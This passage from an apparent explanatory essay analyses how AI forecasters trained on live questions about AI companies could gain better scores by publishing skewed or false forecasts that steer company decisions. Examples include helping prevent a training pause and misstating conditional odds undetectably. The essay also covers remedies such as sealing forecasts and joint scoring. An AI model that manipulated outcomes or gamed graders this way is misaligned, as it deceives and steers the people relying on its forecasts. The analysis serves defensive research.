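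More recent systems let the model find its own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model attempt each of 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions eight times. In each attempt it could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, while three filters removed anything from after the cut-off date. The researchers hid the market price because models that can see it mostly copy it.

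The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by leaving out any that the market considered nearly certain. Training did more for calibration, where the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points.

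In both projects the answers were already settled when training began, so the model's only way to a better score was a better estimate.

Some developers do train models on live questions, whose outcomes can still be influenced. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent projects that build live forecasting environments and use the outcomes to reward models. But influencing an event can increase a model's reward only if the reward depends on the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on 512 unresolved Polymarket questions but rewarded them for matching the current market price, so changing an event would not have increased their reward.

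### The best score and the honest forecast

Suppose that after a forecast *f* is published, the chance of the event is *a* + *bf*, where *a* is the chance after a forecast of zero and *b* is how strongly the forecast influences the event. If *b* is 0.2, raising the forecast by 10 points raises the chance by 2 points. The value of *b* is zero for an earthquake and negative for a self-defeating forecast.

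The expected Brier score is

(*a* + *bf*)(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *a* − *bf*)*f*² = *f*²(1 − 2*b*) + *f*(*b* − 2*a*) + *a*.

A *self-consistent forecast*, or fixed point, equals the true chance of the event once the forecast is public. It solves *f* = *a* + *bf*, which gives *f* = *a*/(1 − *b*). An honest forecaster would publish this number, because readers can treat it as the event's actual chance.

The forecast with the best expected score is usually a different number. If *b* is below 0.5, the score is lowest at

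*f* = (2*a* − *b*)/(2 − 4*b*),

or at 0 or 1 if this falls outside the possible range. If *b* is above 0.5, the curve bends the other way and the best forecast is always 0 or 1. Three examples show how much this can matter:

| *a* | *b* | Self-consistent forecast | Its expected score | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after it | Its expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.2344 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.2333 |
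| 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.2050 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1000 |

This follows from the earlier formula for the expected score, (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the true chance *q* is 50 percent. A forecaster who can influence the event can therefore improve the expected score by pushing *q* away from 50 percent, even if the first term grows slightly.

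In the first row, the forecaster understates the chance by about 3 points and gains only 0.001. The second row is the earlier example of a highly exposed launch question. The honest forecast is 70 percent, but 80 percent scores better even though it is 7.5 points too high.

The third row is much worse. A forecast of zero is false, since the event still has a 10 percent chance of happening, but it scores far better than the honest forecast of 25 percent. If the event is a launch, the forecaster gets its better score by making the launch 15 percentage points less likely.

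When *b* is below 0.5 and the best forecast isn't at either end of the range, the best-scoring forecast differs from the self-consistent one by

*b*/(1 − 2*b*) × (self-consistent forecast − 0.5).

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived an equivalent formula. It implies that when a forecast is self-fulfilling, the forecaster exaggerates toward the more likely outcome. The size of the exaggeration depends on *b*, which is probably tiny for most launches. If *b* were 0.0015, the same as the chance of a changed answer in the earlier invented calculation, an honest forecast of 70 percent would shift by only 0.03 percentage points.

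A forecast's effect on the outcome isn't always linear, and sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70 percent. Certain patients have a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. A forecast above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent, while any other forecast leaves it at 90 percent, so no forecast can be right. A forecast of exactly 70 percent has the best expected score, but it denies the patients the extra care. A forecast of delay would have the same problem if managers cut a feature whenever the predicted chance of a delay passed 70 percent.

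### Whether a different scoring rule would help

The Brier score is one of many *strictly proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster who can't influence the outcome does best by stating its true probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that none of these rules solves the problem in general. For each rule, there is a case where the forecaster's influence is weak and only one forecast is self-consistent, but another forecast scores better. The paper also shows that if the influence is a smooth function drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. With the Brier score and linear influence, the exception is when the self-consistent forecast is exactly 50 percent.

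They also give a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most the forecast's distance from 50 percent times the strength of the influence. In the second row of the table, this limit is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 points, which equals the error found there. With *b* at 0.2, the error cannot exceed 10 points.

But an accurate forecast can still steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which the only self-consistent forecast is 80 percent but the best-scoring one is close to zero. Publishing a forecast near zero brings the true chance down almost to that number, so a reader who checked only the forecast's accuracy would see little wrong with it.

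Sometimes more than one forecast is self-consistent. In an example about a bank run, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate if published, because depositors react to the number they read. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so either extreme scores better than the middle forecast. In the earlier example of two AI companies deciding whether to pause training, forecasts of 20 and 80 percent could likewise each prove accurate. If those numbers were 10 and 80 percent instead, 10 percent would score better, and a forecaster that chose it for that reason would help prevent the pause while publishing only accurate forecasts.

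For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true chance as desired, if the influence has a known limit. But the penalties for mistakes then become extremely uneven. With the exponential rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof, and *b* at 0.2, keeping the error to 1 point means penalizing a mistake near 67 percent about 28 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50 percent. Keeping it to a tenth of a point raises that ratio to about 300 trillion. A model trained this way would learn almost nothing about forecasts near 50 percent. They also proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that no rule can meet it for questions with three or more possible answers, such as which company will be first on Arena.

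### Whether training would find the better score

A better score is available to a forecaster with influence, but training may never lead a model to it. The method that Afifi and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several forecasts of the same question with one another. Suppose that a model produces two forecasts of a live question, 0.3 and 0.4, and a website publishes their average. The rewards are:

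| Outcome | Reward for 0.3 | Reward for 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.125 |
| Yes | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.425 |

GRPO subtracts the average reward before it adjusts the model, so each forecast gets credit only for being closer to the answer than the other. After a No, the two forecasts get +0.035 and −0.035. After a Yes, they get −0.065 and +0.065. Both forecasts do much better if the answer is No, which could otherwise teach the model to bring about a No, but the subtraction removes that shared gain.

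The algebra is short. The reward for forecast *fᵢ* is

−(*fᵢ* − *y*)² = −*fᵢ*² + 2*fᵢy* − *y*².

The last term is the same for every forecast of the question, so subtracting the average removes it. The rest pushes each forecast toward the event's current chance. If the average forecast is *F*, the push stops at the self-consistent forecast, where *F* = *a* + *bF*.

The cancellation isn't perfect, because each forecast slightly moves the published average, which in turn moves the outcome they all share. With *G* forecasts, this adds a term proportional to *b*/*G* times the square of a forecast's distance from the average. The term mainly affects how widely the forecasts spread and doesn't directly push them up or down.

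Training would therefore tend toward honesty fairly quickly. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, a forecast of 60 percent makes the true chance 42 percent. If each round of training moves the forecast to the latest true chance, it goes from 60 to 42, 38.4 and 37.7 percent, then settles at 37.5. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that repeated retraining usually finds such a stable point quickly if the influence is smooth enough. Finding the best-scoring point is usually much harder, because it requires knowing how the world would respond to every possible forecast. AI companies make too few big decisions for anyone to learn this.

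In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a simpler kind of training, which treats the outcome as fixed when improving the forecast. They warn that *policy-gradient* methods, which make outputs that earned a high reward more likely, would move toward the best-scoring forecast instead. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but the warning doesn't fully apply when all the forecasts in a group share one outcome.

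It does apply to some methods closely related to GRPO. In the version that gave Turtel and colleagues their best results, the program subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. This estimate can't include the outcome, so the *y*² term stays. If such a program trained on live questions and published a single forecast for each, its forecast in the example would move toward 33.3 percent. If it published the average of four forecasts, each would have only a quarter of the influence, and training would settle at about 36.7 percent, close to the honest forecast of 37.5 percent.

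Ordinary GRPO has a more immediate fault, unrelated to influence. After subtracting the average, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an event has a 70 percent chance and the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.8, then without the division the higher forecast gains 0.06 after a Yes and loses 0.14 after a No, which average to zero, as they should. With the division it gains or loses 1, for an average gain of 0.4, so training keeps pushing the forecast up. Turtel and colleagues found that 39 percent of the forecasts from an ordinary GRPO model were below 10 or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent without the division.

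### How the incentive could return

A developer can bring the incentive back by choosing between finished models. If it runs two versions of a forecaster for a season, each publishing forecasts on different live questions, and keeps the one with the better average score, each version gets full credit for the outcomes it helped to cause. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* when a learning system behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that changing the training method can reveal it. Choosing models by their live scores is a change of this kind.

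The stronger the influence, the fewer questions the developer needs to tell the honest forecaster from the best-scoring one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 290,000 independent questions per version in the first row of the table, 33,000 in the second and 140 in the third. Selection by live score is therefore unlikely to favor a subtle manipulator, but it could easily favor a crude one if there are more than a few questions where the influence is that strong. Scoring both versions on the same questions would remove most of the manipulator's advantage, for the same reason as in GRPO.

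Rewarding trading profit is more dangerous. Suppose that a model holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a launch happens, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2. Publishing a forecast of 90 percent instead of the honest 37.5 percent would raise the chance of the launch to 48 percent and the expected payout by $1,050. The false forecast would incur a heavy penalty under the Brier score, with the expected score rising from 0.23 to 0.43, but no penalty under a profit reward. A larger position would make the same false forecast more profitable. Turtel and colleagues calculated trading profits only to evaluate the finished model. They simulated one-share bets at past prices, which the model couldn't affect.

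A model trained on resolved questions could also learn to state whatever number will score best, rather than the true chance, and keep doing so on live questions. The rewards can't favor either habit because both lead to the same forecasts in training, but the forecasts differ once the model can influence outcomes. Hudson lists this among the ways the problem could arise unintentionally, along with models that search for the forecast with the highest expected score. The possibility is theoretical, and nobody seems to have observed it in a real forecasting system.

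A developer could easily check for the habit by inventing an event and telling the model that its chance will be 30 percent plus one-fifth of whatever forecast the model publishes. An honest model should answer 37.5 percent. An answer of 33.3 percent would suggest that the model was maximizing its score, and an answer of 30 percent would suggest that it was ignoring its own influence. The developer would have to vary the numbers and the wording, since a model that recognized the test might work out the answer it thought the developer wanted.

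### Leaving the questions out

The simplest remedy is to remove AI-developer questions from training. Removing resolved questions would not reduce the model's influence on events, because it cannot affect outcomes that are already settled. Removing live ones would help and would sacrifice little training data, since AI-developer questions are probably only a few percent of the general sets. But a model could still learn to steer events by training on other questions whose outcomes its forecasts can affect, such as those about bank runs, and later apply the habit to AI companies.

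Refusing to forecast AI companies at all would do much more harm. A government agency that can examine a new model for 30 days before its release needs to know when to have its testers ready. Legislators deciding whether to turn a voluntary safety promise into law would like to know how likely the company is to keep it. These forecasts are useful for AI governance because they concern decisions that companies haven't yet made, but this also means the forecasts could influence those decisions.

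A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The developer could let its model forecast AI companies but never use the scores of those published forecasts to train it or to choose between versions. The forecasts might still influence events, but neither training nor selection would reward the model for that. The developer would lose some feedback on how good these forecasts are, though it could get much of it from resolved questions.

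### Sealing forecasts until the answer is known

A developer that wants to train on live questions can keep the forecasts secret until the questions resolve. If nobody at the AI company sees a forecast, it can't affect the company's decision, so forecasting the true probability again earns the best score. The drawback is that nobody can use a secret forecast of a June launch to prepare for it.

The developer can split the questions at random into two equal groups and still publish the forecasts for one. It would seal the forecasts for the other group and score only those for training, so no reward would depend on a public forecast.

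If publishing a forecast affects the outcome, the published forecasts would be slightly wrong, because the model would have learned to predict what happens when nobody sees them. Suppose that a launch has a 35 percent chance if no forecast is published, and a chance of 30 percent plus one-fifth of the forecast if one is. The model would publish 35 percent, and the true chance would become 37 percent. The error would be small unless publication had a strong effect.

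Sealing is also hardest to enforce where forecasts are most likely to influence outcomes. An AI company that trains a forecaster on questions about itself would have to hide the forecasts from its own managers, who may use the same model every day for planning.

### Keeping a model away from its own developer

A developer could instead stop its model from forecasting the developer's own decisions. Staff would then no longer get a forecast of their own launch from a model that training may have rewarded for such forecasts, and any bias the model has toward its developer, such as Claude's toward Anthropic, would matter less.

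But the ban would remove the forecasts most useful to managers, because no company would let a rival's model read its internal messages. The ban would also be hard to define, since ordinary planning advice often contains implicit forecasts.

The ban also wouldn't stop forecasts from influencing the company. If Gemini publishes a forecast of OpenAI's next launch, OpenAI's managers can read it, and Google could still train Gemini on the outcome. So the ban would reduce conflicts of interest more than the incentive to steer. As with exclusion, it would probably be better to ban the reward than the forecast. Anthropic's staff could ask Claude about a launch, but Claude would never be trained on the outcome.

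### Forecasts that depend on the decision

Another approach is to forecast what will happen after each decision the company might make. Instead of giving a single probability that the new model will be first on Arena at the end of July, a forecaster would give one probability if the company launches it in May and another if it launches in June. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast can affect the outcome only by affecting the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. Under these conditions, the chance of the outcome given each decision doesn't depend on the forecast.

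Conditional forecasts are useful for predicting the consequences of a decision, such as a benchmark ranking, an incident or a rival's response. They don't help with the most typical questions about AI developers, where the decision is the answer, as in "If OpenAI decides to launch in June, will it launch in June?"

They also create a new way to cheat. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that fits the Arena question. Suppose that a May launch has a 50 percent chance of putting the model first, a June launch has a 25 percent chance, and managers choose the month with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads them to choose May and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If it falsely gives May 20 percent, they choose June, which halves the company's chance of being first. The forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19 because the June outcome is easier to predict, and nobody discovers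 the lie because the company doesn't launch in May.

One solution is to reward the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for the company using its forecasts. The company would then have to specify exactly what it wants and how much it values each outcome, and the forecaster would be serving those goals. That may suit the company's managers, but a regulator relying on the same forecasts would have reason to worry.

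Boeken and colleagues also propose to remove the reward for predictability directly. If *n* outcomes follow the same decision and the same forecast *f*, and a share *s* of them are Yes, the penalty is

(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

On average, this formula gives the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, however predictable the event is. A shop that offers the same discount to a thousand customers could use it. But the formula divides by zero when there is only one outcome, so it can't score a forecast about the launch of a particular OpenAI model, which can happen only once.

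### Rewards that ignore the outcome

Chan suggests paying human experts a fixed salary and using audits that are more likely to catch larger misstatements. The expert then gains nothing from a predictable outcome and risks a penalty for lying. Chan points out that nobody knows how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. Auditors would also have to recognize a false forecast, which is difficult when several numbers look plausible.

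Chai and colleagues train a forecasting model without showing it how the events turned out, although they didn't develop the method to address the incentives discussed here. Another language model grades whether the forecaster's searches, handling of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record of earlier findings are sound, and gives the lowest possible reward for inventing facts or similarly serious faults. The best trained version scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions from around the start of September 2026, compared with 0.221 for the same model before this training and 0.134 for the human forecasts.

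This kind of reward gives the model no reason to change what an AI company does, even if its forecasts are public and the questions are live. But the model may learn to produce reasoning that only looks good to the grader. Chai and colleagues checked 150 attempts by leading models and found that attempts with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as the others. They take this as proof that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. It could also mean that some of the flaws they looked for do little harm to a forecast.

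### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the outcome in the reward but makes forecasters compete. Under *joint scoring*, each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. If one forecaster makes the event more predictable, the others benefit just as much, so the gain cancels. GRPO's comparison within a group has a similar effect by accident.

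In the earlier question with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, suppose a website publishes the average of two forecasts. If both forecasts are the honest 37.5 percent, each has an expected Brier score of 0.2344. If the first forecaster drops to 36 percent, its score improves to 0.2342, so an ordinary reward would encourage the change. But the other forecaster's score improves more, to 0.2340, so the first forecaster loses under joint scoring.

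For conditional forecasts, Hudson adds a rule about how the decision-maker uses them, such as considering only the most favorable forecast for each option. In the Arena example, suppose the first forecaster falsely gives the May launch 20 percent while the second honestly gives it 50 percent. The managers use the 50 percent and launch in May. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, where lower is better, so lying no longer helps. Hudson proves that when the forecasters all know the true chances and each does the best it can given the others' forecasts, the decision-maker always chooses the option it would have chosen with full knowledge. The proof also shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

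The experimental support comes from an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. When Hudson trained models to exploit their influence, the models became more accurate about the actions the simulated user chose and less accurate about the rest, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Joint scoring prevented this and also removed the behavior from models that had already learned it. Joint scoring doesn't have to use a second model, since one version used two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

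The guarantee is weaker for real forecasters of AI companies because they would know different things. Suppose one forecaster gives a launch a 60 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent. The first beats the second by 0.20 if the launch happens and loses by 0.20 if it doesn't, so each percentage point the first can add to the actual chance of a launch raises its expected lead by 0.004. A model with access to a company's internal messages would disagree with outside models most often and would also have the best opportunity to influence the company's decision.
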